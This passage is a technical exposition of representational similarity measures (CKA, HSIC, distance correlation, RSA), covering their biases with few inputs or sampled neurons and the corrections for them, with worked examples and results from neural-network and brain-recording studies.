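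This sensitivity can be criticised because the next layer of a network can undo such a rescaling and leave the outputs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale is informative because networks with different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. Also, a score that ignored both rotations and the rescaling of single columns would ignore every invertible linear change, and such scores generally cannot distinguish between representations when columns outnumber rows. With 200 prompts and thousands of neurons, a useful score that ignores rotations must therefore be somewhat sensitive to scale.

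When linear CKA adds up agreement, it in effect weights each principal direction by the square of its variance, so a few strong directions can dominate the score. Suppose each table varies in 100 directions, one with variance 10 and the others with variance 0.1 each. If the two models share only the strong direction, which has about half the total variance, and the other 99 are unrelated, the population value of linear CKA is still 100/100.99, or about 0.99.

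### Choosing the bandwidth

The linear kernel has no settings, but the Gaussian kernel needs a bandwidth, σ, for each table. The usual default is the median rule, which sets σ to the median distance between rows. In the running example, this is the median of 19,900 distances, calculated separately for each model.

The four x values of the parabola are between 1 and 4 apart, with a median distance of 2.5. The kernel then takes the following values at the median bandwidth, at a tenth of it and at ten times it:

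| Distance | σ = 0.25 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.0000 | 0.73 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.0000 | 0.49 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.0000 | 0.28 | 0.987 |

With the small bandwidth, the kernel matrix for x is almost the identity, because each point resembles only itself. Gaussian CKA between x and y is then 0.58 for every ordering of the y values, because reordering the points leaves an identity matrix unchanged. The value is therefore not evidence of dependence, even though it seems high. The bandwidth for y makes no difference here, because y has only two distinct values. With activations, where usually no two rows are identical, both kernel matrices approach the identity as the bandwidths shrink, and the plug-in estimate of CKA approaches 1 for any two tables.

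At the median bandwidth, the score does depend on the pairing. The true pairing gives 0.09, and the reorderings give 0.06, 0.09 or 0.94.

With the large bandwidth, the kernel matrix is almost constant, and double centring removes the constant part. The remainder is close to 1/σ² times the centred dot products, because exp(−d²/(2σ²)) is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²) when d is small compared with σ. Gaussian CKA therefore approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. For the parabola, Gaussian CKA is 0.001 and linear CKA is 0. A very wide Gaussian kernel is still characteristic in theory, but in practice it detects little besides linear relations.

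Between these extremes, the exact bandwidth often matters little. In the layer-matching experiment of Kornblith and colleagues, Gaussian CKA found the right layer 80.6% of the time with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, 99.1% with 0.4 and 99.3% with 0.8. In simulations, Zhang, Zhang and Zhou (*Statistical Insights into HSIC in High Dimensions*, 2023) found their test robust to the choice of bandwidth between half and twice the median.

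The median rule can fail when the dependence is on a much finer scale than the spread of the data. Sejdinovic and colleagues simulated pairs (x, y) between −π and π with a density proportional to 1 + sin(ℓx) sin(ℓy), a chequerboard of ripples that becomes finer as ℓ grows. The median distance between two x values is about 1.8, however fine the ripples are. At that bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel gives frequency 3 about 760,000 times less weight than frequency 1, whereas distance covariance gives it only 9 times less. Distance covariance detected the ripples more often. In their other experiment, on uncorrelated but dependent data with 128 points and two columns per table, the Gaussian kernel with the median rule did better than distance covariance. Distances raised to the power 1/3 did better than either in both experiments. The median rule is therefore a reasonable default, but not always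 the best choice.

Papers also write the Gaussian kernel differently. Some divide the squared distance by 2σ² and others by σ². When the bandwidth σ is set to the median distance, two points that far apart have a similarity of 0.61 under the first formula and 0.37 under the second. A Gaussian CKA score is therefore reproducible only if the paper gives the kernel's formula along with the bandwidth.

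### Linear CKA and linear dependence

Interpretability studies mostly use linear CKA, which measures only linear dependence. When X and Y have one column each, it equals the squared Pearson correlation. When they have more, its population value is zero exactly when every column of X is uncorrelated with every column of Y. The theorems that equate zero with independence apply to Gaussian HSIC and distance correlation, but not to linear CKA.

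Kornblith and colleagues preferred the linear kernel because the Gaussian one gave similar results in most of their experiments. This agreement is only weak evidence that the relations between layers are mostly linear, because a Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth behaves like a linear one. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019) also proved, in *Distance-based and RKHS-based dependence metrics in high dimension*, that when columns greatly outnumber rows, even Gaussian HSIC and distance covariance come close to a sum of squared column-by-column covariances.

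### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists used a similar method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), before CKA reached machine learning. They record the responses of two systems, such as a brain area and a neural network, to the same stimuli, compute the distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli within each system, and compare the two distance matrices. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely the same method once RSA includes a centring step. The cosine between two double-centred matrices of squared Euclidean distances is exactly linear CKA. As with the link between distance covariance and HSIC, this holds because double centring turns squared distances into −2 times the centred dot products.

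Most versions of RSA leave out the centring, which can inflate their scores. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives an example with three stimuli where uncentred RSA is about 1/3 and linear CKA is 0. Placing three prompts at −1, 0 and 1 in the first model and at 1, −2 and 1 in the second reproduces these values. The squared distances are then (1, 4, 1) and (9, 0, 9), and the cosine between them is 18/54. Squared distances are never negative, so their uncentred cosine can't be negative either, and with three points it can't fall below 1/3.

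Williams takes the CKA of 0 as correctly showing that the responses are maximally dissimilar. In the reproduction, the second model's values are 3x² − 2, where x is the first model's value, so the second set depends completely on the first. The zero is therefore correct only if similarity means linear similarity. The equivalence doesn't cover versions of RSA that compare distances by rank correlation.

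The main scores differ only in how they transform the distances between prompts before double centring. Linear CKA squares them, distance correlation leaves them unchanged, and Gaussian CKA makes them level off when large. For the four-point parabola, linear CKA is 0, Gaussian CKA with the median rule is 0.09, and dCor² is 0.19. The table below gives the meaning of the population values, assuming the data have the moments each measure needs.

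| Measure | Zero means | One means | What to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| dCor | Independence | One table is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other | Nothing, if distances are Euclidean |
| Gaussian HSIC | Independence | Nothing; values always stay below 1 | A bandwidth for each table |
| Gaussian CKA | Independence | The saturated distances are proportional, as they are for any such copy under the median rule | A bandwidth for each table |
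| Linear CKA | No column of X correlates with any column of Y | One table is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other | Nothing, though rescaling single columns changes the score |

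## Why few inputs make unrelated data look alike

The plug-in estimates of dCor and CKA average over every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. A prompt's distance from itself is always 0, so these self-pairs agree perfectly between any two tables, related or not. With few prompts and many columns, this agreement can make up nearly the whole score.

### The zeros on the diagonal

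The diagonal of a distance matrix holds each sample's distance to itself. Cope warned in 2009 that these entries remain very different from the others even after double centring. This inflates distance covariance, and the inflation grows with the number of columns in the data.

Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, calculated the mismatch between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of A, the centred distance matrix of X. If α is the expected distance between two different rows of X, the entries of A average α/n off the diagonal and α/n − α on it. With 200 prompts and an average distance of 100, those averages are 0.5 and −99.5.

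If X and Y are unrelated, each product A(k, l)B(k, l) averages the product of the two separate averages. The n diagonal products then average (1 − 1/n)²αβ each, and the n(n − 1) other products average only αβ/n² each. Together they add up to (n − 1)αβ. The squared distance covariance divides this total by n², so for unrelated tables it averages

(n − 1)αβ / n²

although the population value is 0. The diagonal supplies all but 1/n of this amount, or 99.5% of it with 200 prompts.

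The bias shrinks as prompts are added, because the diagonal holds only n of the n² entries, but it grows with the number of columns, p, because distances increase while the differences between them do not. If the columns are independent and standard normal, the distance between two prompts is typically about √(2p), with a standard deviation of about 1 regardless of p. With 4,096 columns, the average distance is about 90, and nearly all distances lie within 3 of it. These small differences contain all the information about how the prompts are arranged, but the diagonal has a much larger effect on the result.

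### Unrelated tables with a dCor near 1

In the extreme case where all prompts are equally far apart, every table has the same centred matrix up to a constant factor, with 1/n off the diagonal and 1/n − 1 on it. The plug-in dCor of any two tables is therefore exactly 1. The prompts form a regular simplex, the n-point equivalent of an equilateral triangle. All regular simplexes with n corners are rotated and rescaled copies of each other, and dCor is 1 for such copies.

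Unrelated data approach this case as columns are added. Székely and Rizzo proved that if the columns of each table are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, and X and Y are independent of each other, the plug-in dCor tends to 1 as p and q grow with n fixed. They illustrated this with 30 rows of independent uniform random numbers, drawing one pair of tables for each number of columns:

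| Columns in each table | Plug-in dCor | Bias-corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 128 | 0.986 | −0.002 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.05 |
| 16,384 | 0.9999 | 0.03 |

Two unrelated tables have a dCor of 0.43 even with one column each, the same value as for the four-point parabola. The corrected coefficient, which estimates the square of dCor, stays near 0 throughout.

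The inflation also affects analyses that use many scores at once. Cope notes that applying principal component analysis to a matrix of distance correlations between all pairs of variables produces a spurious component, because the scores share the inflation. A heat map of dCor between all the layers of two models has the same problem, since part of its brightness comes from the diagonals of the distance matrices.

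### The baseline for linear CKA

With a linear kernel, the diagonal entries are large rather than zero, because a prompt's dot product with itself is its squared length. In unstructured data, the dot products between different prompts scatter around 0. The effect on the score is similar, and for linear CKA we can calculate it column by column.

Gröger and colleagues consider two independent tables whose columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The squared sample covariance between a column of X and a column of Y averages 1/(n − 1), like the squared correlation in the first section. Linear HSIC sums these squares over all pq pairs of columns, so it averages pq/(n − 1). In the running example, 8.4 million squares averaging about 0.005 add up to about 42,000.

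Sampling error also inflates the two terms in CKA's denominator, HSIC(X, X) and HSIC(Y, Y). The p true variances contribute about p to HSIC(X, X), and the errors in the p² sample covariances within X contribute about p²/n. For normally distributed data the exact average is p(n + p)/(n − 1), with the corresponding expression for Y. Dividing the averages gives

baseline of linear CKA ≈ √[ p/(n + p) × q/(n + q) ]

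Gröger and colleagues derive only that the baseline scales in proportion to the ratio of columns to rows. To give specific values, the formula above assumes normal data and treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, so its values are calculated, not measured. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation by Smilde and colleagues that differs from this formula only in having n + 1 in place of n.

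With 4,096 columns in each table and 500 prompts, the baseline is 4,096/4,596, or about 0.89. In the running example, which has 200 prompts, it is 0.93. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 with 4,096 columns per table would take about 78,000 prompts. These figures assume that every direction is equally active, which is the worst case for a given number of columns.

Gröger and colleagues checked the trend in simulations with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns. Plug-in CKA between unrelated tables rose with the ratio of columns to rows for normal data and for two distributions with heavier tails. So did similarity scores based on the Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one table can be rotated onto the other.

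### Effective dimension replaces the number of columns

When some directions are more active than others, as in real activations, the same calculation applies with the effective dimension in place of the number of columns. For unrelated tables, the average of HSIC(X, Y) becomes the total variance of X times the total variance of Y, divided by n − 1. The average of HSIC(X, X) becomes approximately the sum of the squared eigenvalues of X's covariance matrix plus the squared total variance over n. If d is the effective dimension of X and e that of Y, the baseline is

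√[ d/(n + d) × e/(n + e) ]

If both tables have an effective dimension of 50 and there are 500 prompts, the baseline is 50/550, or about 0.09. Two layers of 4,096 neurons can therefore have a baseline of 0.89 or 0.09, depending on how evenly their variance is spread.

Here d and e are the true effective dimensions. If d and e are instead the smaller values measured on the sample, the baseline is √(de)/(n − 1), the Josse and Holmes formula from the first section. With 200 prompts, a true effective dimension of 50 is measured as about 40, and both formulas give a baseline of 0.20. The baseline of 0.25 in the first section is for a measured value of 50.

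A similar calculation works for the other measures if d is large enough for the distances between prompts to be nearly equal. Squared dCor requires 4d in place of d, and Gaussian CKA requires about 1.7d when σ is set by the median rule and the kernel has 2σ² in its denominator. The table shows the resulting baselines for two data tables with the same effective dimension and 500 prompts.

| Effective dimension | Linear CKA | Gaussian CKA | dCor² | dCor |
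|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A dCor of 0.5 would thus be unremarkable for two unrelated tables with an effective dimension of 50, while a linear CKA of 0.5 would be far above chance. These approximations are rough. For 30 rows and 32 columns, the formula gives a dCor of 0.90, while Székely and Rizzo print 0.94. (Their column heading and their text disagree on whether the printed values are squared, but squaring would widen the gap.)

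Any processing step that changes the effective dimension, such as averaging activations over the tokens of a text, also changes the baseline. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, describe averaging as a confounder when the data being compared are unrelated. To examine this, they added random noise to a language model's averaged activations 100 times, with both correct and shuffled image–text pairs. Their main comparisons use 1,024 pairs and a bias-corrected form of CKA.

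### Related tables are inflated too

The diagonal also raises the scores of tables that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct two tables whose columns share a signal and whose population linear CKA is ρ², for some ρ between 0 and 1. They prove that with n fixed, the sample value still tends to 1 as columns are added.

For normal data of this kind, the plug-in score is approximately

true value + (1 − true value) × baseline

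Suppose two pairs of layers both have a true CKA of 0.25, measured on 200 prompts. If the first pair has an effective dimension of 50, its baseline is 0.20 and its plug-in score is about 0.40. If the second pair has an effective dimension of 200, its baseline is 0.50 and its plug-in score is about 0.63, so it appears much more similar than the first even though their true CKA is the same.

A high baseline also compresses the scale. With a baseline of 0.89, everything from no relation to a perfect match falls between 0.89 and 1. The formula then converts a plug-in score of 0.95 to a true value of about 0.55.

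### U-centring

Cope suggested leaving the diagonal out of the final average. This removes most of the bias, but the off-diagonal entries still average α/n instead of 0. The remaining bias matters when the number of columns approaches the square of the number of rows. For unrelated tables the size of those in the running example, with all directions equally active, the squared coefficient would still be about 0.22 after dropping the diagonal.

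Székely and Rizzo solved this by changing the centring as well. Their 2013 paper contains an unbiased estimator of the squared distance covariance, and their later version of the procedure has become known as U-centring. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, give the formulas, which amount to four steps:

1. Compute the distances a(k, l) and b(k, l) as before.
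2. For k ≠ l, subtract from a(k, l) the total of row k divided by n − 2 and the total of column l divided by n − 2. Then add the total of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Set the diagonal to 0. Call the result A\*(k, l), and obtain B\*(k, l) from b(k, l) in the same way.
3. Multiply A\* and B\* entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n(n − 3). This is the unbiased estimate of the squared distance covariance.
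4. Divide it by the square root of the product of the same quantity for X with itself and for Y with itself.

Ordinary double centring makes each row sum to zero only when the large diagonal entry is included, whereas U-centring makes the off-diagonal entries in each row sum to zero without it. These constraints leave fewer entries free to vary, so the divisor is n(n − 3) rather than n(n − 1). The method needs at least four rows.

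Step 4 gives the bias-corrected estimate of dCor², which lies between −1 and 1. Because this estimate can be negative, it should be used without taking the square root.

The four-point parabola, x = (−2, −1, 1, 2) and y = x² = (4, 1, 1, 4), makes a small worked example. The rows of the x distances add up to 8, 6, 6 and 8, and the whole matrix adds up to 28. The entry for the first two points is therefore 1 − 8/2 − 6/2 + 28/6 = −4/3. The full matrix is:

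| A\* | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 | −4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 | 0 |

For y, every row of distances adds up to 6, and the whole matrix adds up to 24. U-centring gives:

| B\* | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

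The products add up to −8. Dividing by n(n − 3) = 4 gives a squared distance covariance of −2. The same calculation gives 8/3 for x with itself and 6 for y with itself, so the corrected coefficient is −2/√(8/3 × 6) = −2/4 = −0.5.

This is a strange result, given that x determines y completely. Of the 24 possible orderings of the y values, 16 give −0.5 and 8 give 1. These scores average exactly 0, as they should for shuffled data, whereas the plug-in dCor averaged 0.61 over the same orderings. The correction has removed the bias, but with four points the individual scores are still almost entirely noise.

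The noise shrinks quickly as rows are added. A result by Gao and colleagues implies that for unrelated data with many columns, the corrected coefficient has a standard deviation of about √2/n. That is 0.05 with 30 rows, in line with the scatter in Székely and Rizzo's table, and 0.007 with 200. (The same kind of result allows a t-test of independence without any shuffling.)

### Unbiased HSIC and debiased CKA

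For kernels, Song and colleagues published an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2012. It starts by setting the diagonals of the kernel matrices K and L to zero. It then needs three totals:

- S, the sum of the products of matching entries of K and L;
- T, the sum of all entries of K times the sum of all entries of L;
- R, the sum over all prompts of K's row total times L's row total.

In the form that Gröger and colleagues give, the estimate is

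HSIC = [ S + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2R/(n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The three terms correspond to the three expectations in the definition of HSIC. The divisors ensure that the estimate uses only combinations of different prompts, so it never compares a prompt with itself.

This is U-centring in another form. With the parabola's two distance matrices in place of K and L, S is 48, T is 28 × 24 = 672 and R is 168, which gives (48 + 112 − 168)/4 = −2, the same value as before.

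Debiased CKA uses this estimator for the numerator and for both terms of the denominator. It works with any kernel, takes about as much computation as the plug-in version and, like the corrected distance coefficient, ranges from −1 to 1. The correction is specific to HSIC, but Gröger and colleagues developed an alternative that works for any similarity measure by comparing the observed score with scores from shuffled pairs. They found that, for CKA, it closely matches the debiased version.

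With enough inputs, the correction makes little difference. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares representations with 1,024 and 2,048 columns on 25,000 inputs. Under the baseline formula, plug-in CKA for unrelated tables of this size is at most about 0.05. The paper still uses the debiased version, and its scores for shuffled pairs were at most 0.00054.

### Why a ratio of unbiased terms is still biased

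Debiased CKA has an unbiased numerator, and the two HSIC terms in its denominator are unbiased for a fixed set of columns. The score is still biased in general, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the numerator is always 1, the true denominator is 2, and the estimated denominator is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The estimated denominator is correct on average, but the estimated ratio is 1 or 1/3 with equal probability, so it averages 0.67 when the true ratio is 0.5.

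This problem does not affect unrelated data. Shuffling the rows of Y changes the numerator but not the denominator. The numerator averages exactly 0 over all possible shufflings, so the ratio does too. Debiased CKA therefore correctly averages 0 for unrelated tables, though its scores for related tables can be somewhat too high or too low.

Xiong and colleagues proved that CKA has no unbiased estimator when both the inputs and the neurons are random samples, so no formula can remove this bias entirely. In their example, every neuron of one model follows the same response pattern, and each neuron of the other follows that pattern with probability θ and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is θ/√(2θ² − 2θ + 1). A researcher who samples N neurons from the second model learns about θ only from how many of them follow the first pattern. The average of any estimator based on that count is a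 polynomial in θ, but the true CKA is not, so the two can't be equal throughout any range of θ. Similar reasoning applies when only the inputs are a sample.

Errors in the denominator can also affect comparisons between models. Xiong and colleagues ranked pairs of neural networks and monkey brain areas by similarity, using small samples of images and neurons. CKA recovered the true ranking less accurately than a distance built from the same three HSIC terms without dividing them, especially when the samples were small. They attribute the difference to the extra terms CKA must estimate for its normalization.

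### Random and shuffled brain recordings

Kornblith and colleagues added the debiased version to an update of their paper on CKA, but Murphy and colleagues observed in 2024 that studies were still publishing plug-in scores. Murphy and colleagues set out to show how this affects comparisons between neural networks and the brain, where researchers often have thousands of measurements per image but only a few hundred images.

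The first test compared two matrices of pure noise, each with 1,024 rows. One had 1,024 columns of normal random numbers, and the other had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Plug-in CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near 0. The baseline formula gives about 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000. The baseline can't rise further in this design because the first matrix always has as many rows as columns.

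They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same images. One set used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels. It covered three participants and 720 images, with 839 to 1,104 voxels per participant in the primary visual cortex. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. It covered three participants and 1,854 images, with 39 sensors.

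For each layer of the classifiers, they computed plug-in and debiased CKA with the recordings matched to the images, with the recordings shuffled across images, and with random numbers in place of the recordings. They averaged the shuffled and random scores over five repetitions per participant.

| Data compared with the classifier | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
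| Shuffled fMRI | Clearly positive | About 0 |
| Matched fMRI | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| Shuffled MEG | Clearly positive | About 0 |
| Matched MEG | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

Plug-in CKA gave almost the same score whether or not the brain recordings were matched to the right images, and replacing the recordings with random numbers also gave high scores. For MEG, a researcher who didn't run a shuffled control could have reported an alignment even though debiased CKA gave no evidence of one. Murphy and colleagues caution that different preprocessing or more data might still reveal an alignment.

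The choice of estimator also changed the conclusion drawn from fMRI data. Earlier work had found that early visual areas resemble the early layers of image classifiers, and later areas resemble the later layers. Murphy and colleagues recovered this pattern only with debiased CKA. They also tested the effect of shuffling the images. In the primary visual cortex, which had a positive debiased score for early layers, the scores fell gradually as they shuffled a larger share of the images. In the left parahippocampal place area, a later visual region with a debiased score near 0, shuffling changed neither the biased nor the debiased score.

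In tests by Murphy and colleagues, shuffled brain recordings and random numbers gave different plug-in CKA scores, which they suggest is because CKA responds partly to a general pattern typical of brain recordings. A difference in effective dimension would be a simpler explanation. Shuffling rows leaves the correlations between voxels intact, so the effective dimension and the baseline stay the same. Random numbers have no such correlations, so their effective dimension is close to the number of voxels and their baseline is higher. This would also explain why giving each random column the mean and standard deviation of a real voxel made no difference, since the columns were still independent of each other.

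## What changes when the features are also a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for having few inputs (rows) but not for having only some of the neurons (columns). That is fine when a table holds every neuron in a layer, but an electrode array in a brain records at most a few thousand neurons out of many millions, so its columns are a sample as well as its rows. Sampling few neurons usually lowers scores, including debiased ones, whereas having few inputs inflates plug-in scores.

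### When the columns are a sample

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) point out in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that researchers can usually read every neuron in an artificial network. If they do, and the question is about that particular layer, they don't need to correct for sampling of columns. The columns are a sample if the researcher saves only a random subset of neurons to reduce storage, or compares a subset of the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as combinations of rarely active features. The same problem arises whenever one of the two tables comes from a brain.

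How the features are selected also matters. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that single neurons sampled at random give undistorted estimates of the distances between responses. The 100 most active features in a layer are not a random sample, and none of the corrections below would account for how they were selected.

### Why fewer neurons lower the score

CKA falls even when the distances are undistorted, because of its denominator. With linear kernels, HSIC(X, X) sums the squared covariances of all pairs of columns of X, including each column paired with itself. These self-pairs are large because a column's covariance with itself is its variance. They are a negligible share of the pairs in a population of millions, but 1 in 20 of the pairs in a sample of 20 neurons. HSIC(X, Y) has no self-pairs if the two tables contain different neurons, so sampling inflates the denominator but leaves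 the numerator correct on average.

Suppose every neuron has variance 1 and the whole population has effective dimension d. The squared covariance between two different neurons then averages about 1/d, whereas each self-pair contributes 1. With p sampled neurons, the average over all p² pairs is (1/d)(1 + (d − 1)/p), so sampling inflates HSIC(X, X) by a factor of 1 + (d − 1)/p. If Y has effective dimension e and q sampled neurons, then

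measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √[ (1 + (d − 1)/p) × (1 + (e − 1)/q) ]

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive this approximation for debiased CKA in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. It does not depend on the number of inputs, so collecting more inputs does not remove the bias. The table shows its values for two separate samples from the same population, where the true CKA is 1.

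| Neurons in each sample | Effective dimension 50 | Effective dimension 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The effect is small for whole layers. In the running example, with 4,096 and 2,048 neurons and an effective dimension of 100 in each model, the score would be about 3.5% too low, even if we regarded the neurons as a sample from some larger population. Keeping only 100 random neurons from each layer would halve the score.

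The bias multiplies the true score, so a true CKA of 0 stays at 0. Sampling neurons therefore does not make unrelated tables look alike, and tests on unrelated data cannot reveal the bias. Murphy and colleagues took debiased CKA's near-zero scores on random matrices as a sign that the score no longer depended on the number of neurons. Chun and colleagues object that this shows only that the correction for inputs works. For related tables, the score still depends on how many neurons the researcher recorded.

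### How sampled eigenvectors spread out

Kang and colleagues explain the same loss using the eigenvectors of the centred kernel matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the inputs, such as one that separates prompts about code from prompts about cooking, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the neurons vary along that pattern. Linear CKA is a sum of the squared overlaps between the eigenvectors of X and those of Y, weighted towards patterns with large eigenvalues.

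With few neurons, each eigenvector of the sampled matrix is a blend of several eigenvectors of the population matrix. This blending, called delocalization, is easiest to see when one eigenvalue is large and all the others are equal. By a classical result in random matrix theory, the sampled eigenvector points partly in the true direction when the large eigenvalue is more than 1 + √(n/p) times the others. With n = 200 inputs and p = 50 neurons, this threshold is 3. Below it, the squared overlap with the true eigenvector is of the order of 1/n, about what a random direction would give.

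In real data the eigenvalues usually decline gradually, often roughly as a power law, and the weaker eigenvectors mix with their neighbours first. Kang and colleagues show that more of the leading eigenvectors stay reliable as the number of recorded neurons grows. A rough argument suggests that the number of reliable eigenvectors grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. For eigenvectors with eigenvalues near λ, sampling p neurons causes mixing proportional to λ/√p, while the gap between the kth eigenvalue of a power law and the next is proportional to λ/k. The mixing exceeds the gap once k reaches the order of √p, so recording four times as many neurons would only double the number of reliable eigenvectors. Adding inputs barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

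To test the theory, they took random projections of the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, and compared the sampled eigenvectors with those of the full layers. The overlaps matched the predictions. The CKA between a layer and its own sample fell as the number of sampled neurons fell.

Sampling can also reverse a ranking. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain and two models, one that matched the brain's three strongest patterns and one that matched the next three. They scored the models with a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives the top ten eigenvectors equal weight. The second model was the better match overall, but with 200 inputs and 30 neurons it scored lower than the first, because sampling had blurred the weaker patterns more. CKA is less vulnerable when a researcher compares several fully observed models with the same recording. The recording's inflated HSIC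 with itself is then the same for every model, and each CKA numerator is correct on average, so only noise can change the order. This protection disappears when the recordings differ, for example when a researcher compares two brain areas.

Kang and colleagues also estimate population values from a sample. They assume that the true eigenvalues follow a power law, estimate how steeply it falls, and calculate how much blending to expect. They then search for the population overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with a true CKA of 1, this gave estimates close to 1 from only about 20 neurons. They also applied the method to 32 vision models and 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in V2, a visual area of the primate brain, and the estimates were consistently higher than the raw scores. The true values for V2 are unknown, so the increase does not show that the estimates are accurate.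 The estimates also depend on the assumed power law.

### Correcting for inputs and neurons together

Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the self-pairs, so their estimate of HSIC(X, X) averages only over pairs of different inputs and different neurons. The numerator needs no change if the two tables contain different neurons. Their estimate of each HSIC term is unbiased. Dividing the terms still leaves some bias in CKA, but in their tests it was much smaller than the bias from sampling neurons. The corrected score can exceed 1, and it becomes unstable if the few available neurons make a term in the denominator close to zero.

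The first test used simulated inputs with 300 independent dimensions. Two sets of neurons had random weights drawn from the same distribution, so the true CKA was 1. With 200 inputs and 200 neurons in each set, the usual debiased score was about 0.40, as the formula predicts. The new estimator gave about 1, and still did with far fewer neurons.

The test on real data used recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of natural images, with 1,046 electrodes in one animal and 960 in the other. It compared separate groups of electrodes from one brain region of one monkey, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. With 2,000 images, the plug-in and debiased scores both fell well short of 1 and changed with the number of electrodes. The new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

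Chun and colleagues then compared the same region across the two monkeys. The corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1 (an early visual area), 0.45 for V4 (an intermediate one) and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late one). The scores of the best-matching layers in image classifiers fell by a similar factor from V1 to IT. Relative to the agreement between the monkeys, the networks therefore did about equally well in all three areas, so their lower score for IT need not mean that they model late vision poorly.

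### A distance without a ratio

Since no estimator of CKA can be entirely unbiased when both inputs and neurons are samples, Xiong and colleagues study a quantity that avoids the division. The squared centred kernel distance (CKD) is

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)

The kernels are linear and divided by the number of neurons, so that a table does not score higher just because it has more neurons. CKD is 0 when the two centred kernels are identical. It is a sum of three terms, so unbiased estimates of the terms add up to an unbiased estimate of CKD. The first two terms use the estimator of Chun and colleagues, and the third uses the ordinary unbiased HSIC.

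With n inputs and with p and q sampled neurons, let ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q. Xiong and colleagues prove that

variance of the CKD² estimate < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

for a constant C discussed below. Because ε adds up the contributions of inputs and neurons, the scarcer of the two limits the accuracy. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.021. Doubling the inputs reduces it only to 0.0205, but doubling the neurons reduces it to 0.011. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend roughly equal numbers of inputs and neurons, unless one costs much more to collect. In their ranking of brain areas and networks, balanced samples did about as well as, or better than, samples with ten times as much data on only one side.

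The bound also tightens as the representations become more alike. If ε is 0.01, the bound on the standard deviation is about 0.1√C when CKD² is 1 and 0.01√C when the representations are identical.

### What the bound leaves out

Natural images and prompts can vary in a huge number of ways, but the dimension of the input space does not appear in ε because each HSIC term is an average over random pairs of inputs and neurons. Its error depends on how much the averaged products vary and on the number of independent draws, much as a poll's error depends on the number of people asked and not on the size of the country. Estimating a neuron's response to every possible input is much harder because the sample has to cover the whole space. For a moderately smooth response in a 10-dimensional space, a standard formula implies that halving the squared error takes 64 times as many inputs.

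Xiong and colleagues checked this in random networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, in trained image classifiers and in monkey recordings. The variance behaved similarly for images like the classifiers' training data and images from a different data set, and it behaved similarly across brain areas.

The constant C makes the bound hard to use for planning an experiment. It contains a number that the proof does not specify, multiplied by the larger of the fourth moment of the neurons' responses and its square. The fourth moment is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, so a few extreme activations can make it large. It is at most 1 if responses lie between 0 and 1. For unbounded activations, Xiong and colleagues limit the fourth moment using how quickly responses change with the input, but this limit grows with the square of the input dimension if the inputs fill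 a cube of fixed side length. A normalization layer prevents that growth.

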